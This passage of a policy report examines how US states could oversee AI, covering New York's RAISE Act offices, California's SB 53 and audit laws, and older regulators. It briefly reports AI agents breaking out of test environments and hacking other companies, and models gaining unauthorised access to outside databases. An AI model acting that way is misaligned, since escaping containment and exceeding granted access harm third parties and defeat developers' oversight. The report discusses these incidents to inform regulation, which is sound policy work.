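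By April 2025 Washington had filled all nine technical posts in the section, but NRC's *Final Washington Periodic Meeting Summary* (2025) describes staff still working towards their qualifications while contractors helped with the riskier inspections. The contractors also helped clear more than 85% of the licensing backlog. A state that wants contractors to cover a similar gap in AI testing will need to find some who don't also work for the developers.

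The same Mississippi health department let faults in Jackson's water system go uncorrected for years. Federal reviewers examined its radiation programme soon after the resignations, when only one inspector was fully qualified, and probation made the problem public. The programme grew from 18 posts to 26 and met the NRC's standard within three years. The outside check made the staffing failure hard for the state's leaders to ignore, but it does not explain the whole difference between the two cases, because Jackson's pipes needed far more money than a radiation office does.

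That check is becoming lighter. In February 2026 the NRC extended the usual gap between reviews from four years to five, closed its review board's meetings to the public and moved more of the work online, according to its *Implementation of Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program and Management Review Board Efficiencies*. The strongest programmes can now go six years between reviews. The NRC plans six reviews in fiscal year 2027, half as many as it carried out in 2024. Programmes under heightened oversight keep their shorter cycles, and those on longer cycles will have a remote meeting halfway through. Even so, Mississippi's programme lost its director and three key colleagues in a single month, a change that a good rating from five years earlier would not reflect.

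### Insurance regulators share their specialists

Each state supervises the insurers that do business there, and many review the statistical models that insurers use to set prices. A small insurance department may have few people who can analyze these models, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which the states' chief insurance regulators run, employs actuaries and data scientists to help.

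When an insurer files a pricing model with a state, the state can ask the NAIC's reviewers to examine it. They send back technical questions and a written assessment, and the state still decides whether to approve the prices. Insurers often file similar models in many states, so one good review can save several regulators from starting again. Sharing reviews in this way is a practical answer to the worry that fifty states would repeat one another's work on AI.

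Insurance departments also have steady income from the fees and assessments that insurers pay, and insurers often cover the cost of their own examinations. Examiners can demand a company's records without waiting for a complaint.

Since 2025 the regulators have been developing a common tool for examining insurers' AI. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) describes the tool's four sets of questions, which cover how much insurers use AI, how they govern it, what their high-risk systems do and what data their models rely on. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, including large states such as California and Florida and small ones such as Vermont and Rhode Island.

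The pilot states agree on which companies to approach and use the questions in different kinds of examination, according to NAIC (2026). Their regulators meet weekly to compare notes, according to the law firm Bressler (2026), so an insurer that described the same system differently to two states might be caught.

At a meeting recorded by NAIC (2025), Commissioner Humphreys said the association had no authority to make states try the tool. An insurance trade group argued at the same meeting that further guidance would be enough, without a model law on AI. As of August 2026, the regulators expected to publish a fifth version of the tool for comment in September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

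So far, the tool supports document review. Insurers write the answers, and no one at the state has to run a model. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, thinks regulators mostly want "to get smart about how insurers are using AI". That aim is modest, but an examiner who doubts an insurer's answer can demand the records behind it and ask colleagues in 11 other states what they were told.

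### Forty scientists and three voting systems

California counties may use only voting systems that the secretary of state has approved, and the secretary must review approved systems periodically. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* cites both requirements. When Debra Bowen took office as secretary in January 2007, she announced a review of every approved system.

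Bowen's office did not have the staff for this, so it contracted with the University of California. David Wagner of Berkeley led the reviews of documents and source code (a program's human-readable instructions). Matt Bishop of Davis led the accessibility checks and the "red teams" that attacked working machines. The teams also included people from other universities and private companies.

The reviewers could investigate any weakness they noticed, including one that a dishonest employee of the manufacturer might exploit, whereas an ordinary certification test checks a machine against a list of requirements. In its published questions and answers, the California Secretary of State (2007) quoted a federal advisory committee's call for "open-ended research for vulnerabilities" by people with the complete source code, documents and working equipment.

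Bowen depended on her power over approvals to get the code. Five of the eight manufacturers she asked did not submit it, according to Nextgov's *Studies find coding flaws persist* (2008). Four had no plans to operate systems in California after the end of the year, and the fifth missed the deadline. Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia submitted theirs. Election Systems and Software lost approval for its InkaVote Plus system that August and regained it, with conditions, only after reviewers had examined its code and tested attacks on the machine.

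The main review began on May 31, and Bowen announced her decisions on August 3. Its teams found serious weaknesses in all three systems. Bishop (2007), *Overview of Red Team Reports*, states that the red teams could compromise the security of every system they tested. In Diebold's, malicious software placed on a single machine could have spread through a county's whole election system. The systems had already passed the tests that California required for approval, so the review's direct testing found faults that those earlier tests had missed.

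Bishop also said that the teams ignored safeguards that counties might use, such as locked storerooms and tamper-evident seals. An attack would often have been harder in a real election. Ignoring them was still reasonable, because they varied between counties and the state could not count on all of them.

Six months before a presidential primary, Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems and then reapproved them with stricter security conditions. Counties could use only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine in each polling place, mainly for voters with disabilities. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that Hart faced lighter conditions, with no limit on the number of machines.

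About 40 people worked on the documents, code and attacks. If all of them had worked full time for two months, the total would have been less than seven person-years. That much labour would cost roughly $0.9 million today at the rate for Colorado's lawyers ($141,000 a year each), or $2.3 million at the rate for the national AI testing center ($350,000). A state could examine a widely used benefits or hiring system this way without first building a permanent team of ten.

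A state would then have to decide what to do when the software changes. California could approve a specific version of a voting system and require counties to keep using it. But many AI vendors change their products every few weeks. The scientists who examined the old version will have returned to teaching and won't be available to examine the new one.

### What the regulators had in common

The ratings in this table are a judgement about how far each regulator had what it needed.

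| Condition | Air Resources Board | Radioactive materials | Insurance | 2007 voting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fees | Yes | Yes, though some states let them fall behind costs | Yes | No, a single contract |
| Power to demand access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable test method | Yes, which helped Volkswagen cheat | Yes | For pricing models, but not yet for AI | No, open-ended by design |
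| Shared staff | Some joint work with the EPA | Yes | Yes | Yes, from universities |
| Outside check on the regulator | University researchers, by chance | Regular federal reviews | Peer reviews, mainly of financial supervision | Published reports and a public hearing |
| Decades of experience | Yes | Yes in most states, no in Indiana | Yes | No |

Only the power to demand access was present in all four cases. In three of them, the company also needed the regulator's permission to operate or sell, and in insurance it often needed approval for its prices. Under most of the AI laws described so far, however, employers and developers can put a system into use first, and the state has to find out about it later.

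Steady fees mattered most for keeping a team together. The voting review did not need them because it lasted one summer. Washington and Mississippi raised their radiation fees while repairing their programmes, and Wood advised other states to set fees that cover the full cost of staff, systems and consultants. A state could charge AI developers in the same way, as New York plans to do.

Decades of experience helped these regulators, but a state can borrow much of it. Indiana adopted the NRC's rules and licensing guides and wrote training procedures similar to the NRC's, so four people could start with methods that others had refined since the 1960s. No federal agency offers states anything comparable for hiring software or benefits systems. But the insurance regulators built their association themselves, and a group of states could do the same for AI. Their association could employ a few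 AI specialists and keep a common set of tests, and member states could review one another's work.

Such a body would be better suited to testing hiring software than frontier models, because its tests for frontier models would soon go out of date and each developer would have to trust it with an unreleased model.

### Is California too big to be a guide?

Two of these cases come from California, the most populous state, and its size clearly helped in one of them. Volkswagen could not easily give up the California market, and the state could afford a laboratory and hundreds of engineers. Few states could build another Air Resources Board. Many have instead copied California's vehicle rules, which lets them apply the same standards without building their own laboratory.

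The voting review depended less on the state's size. Ohio commissioned a similar study later in 2007, again with university teams, although Ohio is also a large state. A smaller state might have more trouble getting source code, because a manufacturer could decide that the market was too small to justify sharing it. Manufacturers would find it harder to refuse several small states that asked together.

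The regulation of radioactive materials provides much better evidence about small states. Arkansas oversees 162 licences with seven staff, and Wyoming, North Dakota and Rhode Island all had adequate programmes in 2024. These states' work is closer to supervising audits than to inventing new tests. They apply methods that others wrote, with training from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A state checking hiring software could do the same if such methods and training existed.

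Small teams are vulnerable to departures, however. Indiana's four technical staff have about 53 licences each, and losing one person would raise that to 71. Ron Rogers, who led Mississippi's recovery, warned in 2025 that one key departure in licensing or inspection could still cause trouble. A large state has more people to cover the work when someone leaves.

Large states don't necessarily use their advantages. New York, with around six times as many people as Arkansas, asked the NRC in 2023 to take back the job of checking the designs of radioactive devices. And researchers at a university in West Virginia, one of the smaller and poorer states, took the measurements that began the Volkswagen case, using portable equipment and a modest grant.

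## New York's frontier AI office and university testing centre

New York is setting up a frontier AI regulator that will be funded by fees from the companies it oversees, as the agencies that license radioactive materials are. The state also hopes to use university scientists, as California did for its 2007 review of voting machines. An office in the Department of Financial Services will collect developers' reports, a unit under the attorney general will take violators to court, and a research centre based at Binghamton University will test models. None of the three has a clear legal right to examine a model without the developer's consent.

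### What the RAISE Act requires

The office gets its duties from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, borrows much of its language from California's law. One of the main differences is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

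The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It aims to limit "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

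"Large" developers in the table are those above the $500 million revenue threshold, counting affiliated companies.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly, and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release |
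| Report critical safety incidents to the office | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
| Send the office summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Register and pay a share of the office's costs | Large developers | Before operating in New York, with renewal every two years |

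A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. But the Act does not set the danger thresholds or require developers to hire an outside evaluator. A company that promises little in its framework can comply more easily than one that promises a lot, although the Act does call for detail.

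The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and breaches of the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones.

### Incidents the office may never hear about

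When Hochul presented the office to the press in September 2026, several AI companies had recently admitted that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Companies might not have to report many incidents of that kind to the office.

The Act counts the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but such a risk must meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If an agent hacked a company, hurt nobody and did modest damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had used deception to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed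 to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which the developer is the first to judge.

The office has some ways around this. Members of the public can report incidents too, and the attorney general's office runs a portal for whistleblowers at technology companies. The Act also lets the office write rules requiring additional reports, which could include developers' near misses. That may be the most useful rule it could write, since people discover most faults in a new technology before those faults kill anyone.

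Outsiders will see little of how the office handles the information it receives. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2028. The State Comptroller, whose auditors exposed the weak enforcement of New York City's hiring law, could presumably still examine the office's files.

### How the developer fee works

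The Act sets no amount or cap for the fee. The department charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for what it spends on administering the law, including indirect costs. It is not clear whether those shares will depend on revenue, the number of models or something else.

The fee can therefore raise up to the full cost of the office. The table covers two cases, in which either five or ten companies register and pay equal shares. The first two rows use the estimates given earlier for a ten-person evaluation team, and the last two use the approximate budgets of the national institutes.

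| Size of office | Yearly cost | Each of 5 developers pays | Each of 10 developers pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people on ordinary state pay | $1.74 million | $348,000 | $174,000 |
| Ten people at the national center's assumed rate | $3.83 million | $766,000 | $383,000 |
| CAISI's 2026 allocation | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| The British institute's budget | $80 million | $16 million | $8 million |

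A company that barely counts as large would spend about 0.15% of its revenue on a $766,000 share, and most companies that train frontier models earn many times more than the threshold. New York can therefore afford a small, competent office, which Colorado's legislature never planned to fund. The biggest developers could afford even an office on the scale of Britain's, though they would fight it.

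The department can charge only for administering the obligations in the Act, and testing models is not among them. If it billed developers for a testing laboratory, they could argue in court that it had exceeded its legal authority. The department might reply that it cannot tell whether a safety claim is false without testing the model. That argument seems fair but might not succeed. The legislature would also normally have to approve the spending. Because the fee provisions take effect only on January 1, 2027, the department presumably has to pay its first staff from other funds.

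In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the Act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the fee-funded office as one of the ways the law goes further than California's. The office is a real advantage, but registration is much weaker than the certificate a carmaker needs from California's air regulator. A large developer must register and pay to operate in New York, yet the Act doesn't let the office refuse a company because its model is dangerous or its framework is poor. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

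The office can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file, and can also charge it the unpaid fee. A developer therefore cannot save money by refusing to register, though the fine alone would barely affect the largest ones.

### The first staff

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, nine months after signing the original Act and just over three months before it takes effect. Gilman will oversee the rollout as deputy director. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who led compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. The article gives no salary, budget or planned number of staff.

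A former head of compliance is a sensible choice to write rules and set up a reporting system in three months. Someone with that background knows how companies satisfy a regulator on paper, and may notice when they do only that. But the office also needs people who can judge technical claims.

The office may not need many staff. Suppose ten large developers register and each releases four new or substantially modified models a year. The office would have ten frameworks, 40 quarterly summaries and 40 transparency reports to read. If each took a week, that would be 90 weeks of work, or about two full-time people, not counting work on incidents. Some of these documents run to hundreds of pages, but AI tools can help with the first reading.

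At least one of those readers should be a machine-learning engineer. A lawyer can check that a framework covers all ten topics and that one quarter's summary does not contradict the last, but an engineer is much more likely to notice that a company's tests gave the model too little time or too few tools to reveal what it could do. Limiting tests like this is among the easiest ways to produce a reassuring result, and it doesn't require anyone to lie.

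DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until January 1 to register. The office must publish a list of registered developers, so the public will soon know how many companies share its costs.

### The attorney general's unit

Attorney General Letitia James announced a second team on November 17, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will lead enforcement of the law in court. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. EconoTimes reports that James was still hiring for it.

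The unit has many other responsibilities. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists state laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. The unit will also cover privacy, cybersecurity and online scams, propose new policies, and lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office.

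Lending expertise implies that the unit will employ some technical people, which is encouraging, but it may give frontier models the lowest priority. Parents complain when a chatbot harms their child, whereas a misleading safety framework has no obvious victim to report it. New York City's consumer department waited for complaints about hiring software and received almost none, and a busy unit in Albany or Manhattan could also come to rely on complaints.

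ASSET has an advantage over DIGIT because once it sues a company, it can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But it needs some evidence before it can sue, and much of that evidence will reach DIGIT first. The Act requires DIGIT to consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, but leaves the decision to DIGIT. If both teams struggle to recruit an engineer, they would do better to share one than to compete.

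### A research centre spread across the state

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research launched on the same day as the registration portal. The centre will bring together more than 80 scientists to test frontier models independently, according to *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), a release from the governor's office that the State University of New York republished. In the release, Hochul argued that the state could not safely rely on the companies' own assurances.

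This is a change of emphasis from January, when Hochul first announced the centre and SUNY described its goal as "foundational technical research" into the safety, security and transparency of AI. Foundational research and testing require different ways of working. A professor may spend three years on a new method for proving that software behaves correctly, whereas a tester has to say something useful about a model within weeks of its release.

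The centre plans to examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, lists many other research areas, including the mathematical limits of AI, hardware security, biosecurity, and how models work internally. The centre also intends to train researchers and pursue applications in medicine and infrastructure.

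Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, one of two interim co-directors, expects that much of the work will have to be new. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes a Politico report in which Wing says "We need new techniques" for swarms of autonomous agents. Wing wants to know how to detect that such agents are going to do harm, and how to stop them. Wing is probably right about the state of the science, but that means the centre cannot simply adopt a finished set of tests from someone else.

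### What 80 scientists amount to

The 80 New York scientists will stay at their own universities, where they also teach and do other research. If each gave the centre one day a week, they would equal 16 full-time people, compared with the British institute's technical staff of more than 100. The interim co-directors are unlikely to run tests themselves, since Wing is Columbia's executive vice president for research and Greg Morrisett is dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech. The state plans a national recruiting drive, which may bring in people with more time.

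The centre has respectable funding. Spangler (2026) reports in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* a $30 million donation from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and others. SUNY and the state are adding $25 million for research. If the centre spent the $55 million over five years, it would have $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's allocation for 2026. That money would also have to cover the medical applications and the students, although the state has promised further operating and capital support.

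For computing, the centre will use Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes. Empire AI began with $275 million of state money for a computing centre at the University at Buffalo (*New York launches Empire AI consortium*, 2024) and has since grown into a $500 million public-private project. Secunda chairs its board. Other researchers also want to use the computers, and StateScoop reported that Empire AI supports projects on reading CT scans for lung cancer and on speech therapy for children.

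Empire AI's machines will help most with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can strip the safeguards from such a model and measure everything it can do, without asking its developer. The machines will help much less with closed models like those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which run on the company's own computers, because the main limit there is how much access the company gives researchers.

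### Access to models before release

The RAISE Act gives neither DIGIT nor the centre a right to test a model, released or not. The centre would need the developer's consent to examine a model before release, and it is unclear whether any developer has given it. Under the Act, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer could give the centre's scientists access before release without first publishing a transparency report.

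Developers may still hesitate, because the centre's people, unlike the British institute's, work on many campuses. A company that lent the centre a model without safeguards would want to know exactly who could use the model and from where. The centre could address this concern by giving sensitive work to a small group in one secure laboratory. This would also make it easier to track who is testing whose model, which the centre needs to do because many computer science departments take research money or computing credits from AI companies.

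Some legislators want to change the law. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would let regulators scrutinise how companies develop their models and would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). It could also limit the computing power companies use.

Without special access, the scientists can still do a good deal of testing on closed models that are already on sale. If a company states in its transparency report that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, the scientists can buy an ordinary subscription and try to get around the refusals. If they succeed easily and often, the company may have made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could sue. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in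 good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

This would be direct testing in the full sense, and could find a fault that the developer had missed or hidden. But it would happen after the model's public release, and the company could close the researchers' accounts. It also wouldn't reveal anything about models that a company uses only internally. The quarterly summaries cover those models, but DIGIT will have nothing to compare the developer's account with.

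### The link between the scientists and the regulator

FingerLakes1.com reports that the centre will work with DIGIT at the state's request. Hochul's office hopes the centre's scientists will scrutinise developers' safety frameworks, which they can read without permission because developers have to publish them. The Act does not mention the centre, so this is a working arrangement rather than a legal one.

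The confidential material is harder to share. DIGIT must restrict access to reports on internal use to people it has authorised, and it may pass both these and incident reports to "other governmental entities". Binghamton, a state university, might qualify, but the two co-directors work at Columbia and Cornell Tech, which are private. The department's lawyers would have to decide whether a Columbia professor can read a developer's account of a dangerous incident. The simplest solution might be for DIGIT to hire a few of the scientists as part-time consultants and bind them to secrecy.

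Keeping the bodies apart has one benefit. If Congress or a court displaced the RAISE Act, as the White House would like, DIGIT would lose its duties and its fee. The centre relies on donations and university money, so it could continue testing and, unlike CAISI, publish its findings.

### How far each body could get

The last column below is a judgement about early 2027, based on the staff and powers described so far.

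| Body | What it can demand from developers | Technical staff | Highest level within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | Incident reports, summaries, registration | First full-time hire is a lawyer | Document review |
| ASSET | Internal documents, once it has a case | Hiring under way, led by a lawyer | Document review |
| Binghamton centre | Nothing | More than 80 scientists, based elsewhere | Direct testing of released models |

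DIGIT does not supervise audits, and hiring would not fix that by itself. The Act does not require developers to commission audits, so there may be none to supervise. Large developers must publish the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and a summary of the results, but DIGIT does not automatically receive the evaluators' full report or data. A company may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the Act does not expressly entitle DIGIT to see it.

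### Does this suit a financial regulator?

The New York Department of Financial Services supervises rich companies with large legal teams. It reports that it has investigated hundreds of cybersecurity incidents. Banks and insurers already have to notify it of serious ones within 72 hours, the same deadline that AI developers will face. Its staff know how to protect confidential filings and how to tell a frank incident report from an evasive one. They have also begun to treat frontier models as a threat to the firms they supervise. In September a senior New York regulator urged banks and insurers to reconsider their cyber risks when powerful new models appear, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

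All this makes the department a better home for the office than an agency with no experience of hostile, well-advised companies. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the Act extends the department's authority to AI developers outside finance. The department is new to overseeing such companies, but it already has experience reading incident reports.

The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on the points that matter most, legal powers and settled rules. A bank examiner can enter a bank, inspect its books and question its staff, and a bank that refuses may lose its licence. The RAISE Act has no clause giving DIGIT such powers over developers. The department's general powers may include them, but a developer would very likely contest that. Bank examiners also work with accounting rules that change slowly, and every bank keeps roughly the same kinds of books. There are no comparable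 rules for deciding whether a model could help someone release a pathogen.

Lawyers working with one or two engineers could probably do much of the work the Act requires of the state. They could catch a missing report, a broken promise or a contradiction, but they could not work out whether a new model is dangerous. Part-time academics without early access would usually find that out later than the developer's customers.

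DIGIT could narrow that gap without a new law. Its power to require "additional reporting" might let it ask large developers for their full evaluation reports, including the set-up their testers used, instead of summaries. It could then pay a handful of the centre's scientists to review them. A developer might challenge the requirement, and the scientists would still be relying on other people's tests. But they could judge whether those tests were sound and ask for another run if they weren't.

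## California's incident office and the private auditors of California and Illinois

New York copied much of its frontier AI law from California's SB 53, but California did not create a new office to administer SB 53. Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and floods. California hopes to use private auditors for technical judgement, and it enacted two laws to organise them in September 2026. Illinois goes further by requiring the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year.

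### What developers must publish and report

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, protection of unreleased models and incident response, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report covering the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments.

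SB 53 sets no standard for these documents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. State staff can therefore hold a company to its own promises, but they have no official benchmark for judging whether those promises are good enough.

The 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal where members of the public can report incidents too. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments of the models they use internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and describe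 to the office in writing. In New York, developers need the agreement of the state's office to use an alternative schedule.

The public cannot request any of these reports because the statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts them from California's public records law. Officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Even lawmakers may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). In 2027, Cal OES will start publishing a report on the incidents.

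### Why an emergency office receives them

Cal OES coordinates the state's emergency response, carries out its homeland security strategy and oversees its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the reporting portal. This makes it a sensible place to report the worst incidents. If a developer reported that someone had used its model to attack a water utility, the office could quickly alert the utility, the police and other agencies.

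Reading a quarterly risk summary takes a different skill. Before anything has gone wrong, the reader has to judge whether the developer tested the model thoroughly enough to know what it could do. Emergency planners are not specifically trained to do this, and cybersecurity analysts can probably judge only part of it.

The office has also struggled with a big technical project, replacing California's 911 system. It originally expected to finish in 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 it had spent about $457 million and expected to finish in 2030, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It paused the work in late 2024 after call centres had technical trouble, including lost and misrouted calls. There were also concerns about its choice of vendors and how it had tested their systems before use.

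A different part of Cal OES runs that project, and the pandemic caused some of the delay. But choosing technical suppliers and testing their products takes skills similar to those the office would need to question an AI developer.

### Two posts at the emergency office

For the budget year starting in July 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom requested two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53. In the same budget, he requested three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets during evacuations.

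The stated purpose of the two AI posts was to set up ways for people to submit incident reports and risk summaries. The request did not mention analysing them. Legislators had voted for SB 53 without an official estimate of the office's costs because the bill was amended after its fiscal analysis.

Newsom also asked for eight posts and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. Together the two requests come to ten posts and $2.8 million, about midway between the low and high estimates given earlier for a ten-person evaluation team. That much money might pay for a small testing team, but the requests were for collecting reports and enforcing the law, and lawyers would presumably fill most of the posts.

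In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open for a later decision. If the legislature approved them in full, Cal OES would have two people for this work, out of about 1,900 posts. The workload estimate made earlier for New York suggests that two people could just about read everything ten large developers produce, with no time left for incidents. The two salaries would come from California's General Fund, whereas New York can charge its costs to developers.

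### How the first year went

The fullest review of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It notes that some risks of frontier AI became real in the year after the law passed, when models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

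They see the law as a critical first step, but they list some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies it should apply to, how much detail a framework should contain, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also want California to strengthen its network of evaluators and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Scott Singer, the study's lead writer, also helped write the 2025 expert report that proposed "trust but verify" to California. The writers' support for the general approach is therefore unsurprising, and their doubts about verification are more telling. Cal OES has not yet published its first report, so outsiders cannot check how many incidents developers disclosed or whether the office questioned any of them.

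The study's notes on its contributors give a small picture of the job market. Michael Chen worked on the study at the University of Oxford and has since joined Cal OES. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an advisory group member, went to OpenAI. Two more writers joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

The office can evidently attract someone who knows frontier AI policy well, which matters a lot because the budget request was for only two posts. But the companies that SB 53 regulates are recruiting from the same small group of experts and can usually pay more.

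### A public computing cluster on paper

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that could give researchers an alternative to renting computers from large companies. The law only sets up a consortium to draw up a framework for the cluster, within the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the consortium must try to place the cluster within the University of California.

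It is unclear whether the legislature has funded even the plan, so for now California's regulators can't rely on CalCompute for testing. Like New York's Empire AI, a finished CalCompute cluster would help mainly with testing open-weight models.

### Seven bills and no compulsory audit

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the audit, and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

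By July 2026, at least seven California bills, on subjects from health care software to children's chatbots, had contained an audit requirement at some stage, and none had become law with the requirement intact. In *SB 813* (2026), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the main obstacle was the lack of any agreed way to decide who may audit an AI system, what standards auditors must apply and who holds them to account.

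In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to have credentials, follow clear standards and face real penalties for misconduct. Their complaint was reasonable, although trade groups that dislike audits have an obvious reason to demand strict requirements for auditors. Two bills signed on September 9, 2026 are meant to address it. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law.

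### What became of the seven-member commission

SB 813 changed a great deal before it became law. Under the earliest draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model later hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

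By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member AI Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have been two people from AI businesses, an academic, an accountant, the attorney general or a deputy, and one representative each for civil society and workers. The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting the minimum requirements of state law and one for going well beyond them.

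The Chamber of Commerce objected that "no seven individuals" could know enough about health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Assembly committee's staff took the objection seriously and suggested giving the commission more staff or using specialist working groups.

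The legislature then dropped the commission. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the commission's remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The July draft would have placed the commission under the new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which includes California's financial regulator. Its secretary is Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Government Operations Agency has much less experience regulating companies. It also includes the Department of Technology, whose first inventory of high-risk AI systems found none.

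The Chamber's objection was partly right, because one academic and one accountant could not have written good tests for cyberattacks, cancer screening and lending. But a supervisor can, without mastering every field, check whether an auditor has the right specialists, had access to the right data and reported what it found. A small commission with a few technical staff could have done that, one type of system at a time. A process that takes thousands of people many years would produce standards for frontier models that were already out of date.

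The final law may require more judgement from the state than the draft did. The agency no longer has to write its own standards. Instead, each auditor who applies for designation proposes benchmarks and methods, and the agency has to decide whether they are any good. It can look to existing standards, but there are few settled ones for frontier models. The law doesn't require the agency to hire anyone with the expertise to judge the proposals.

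### What a designated auditor has to do

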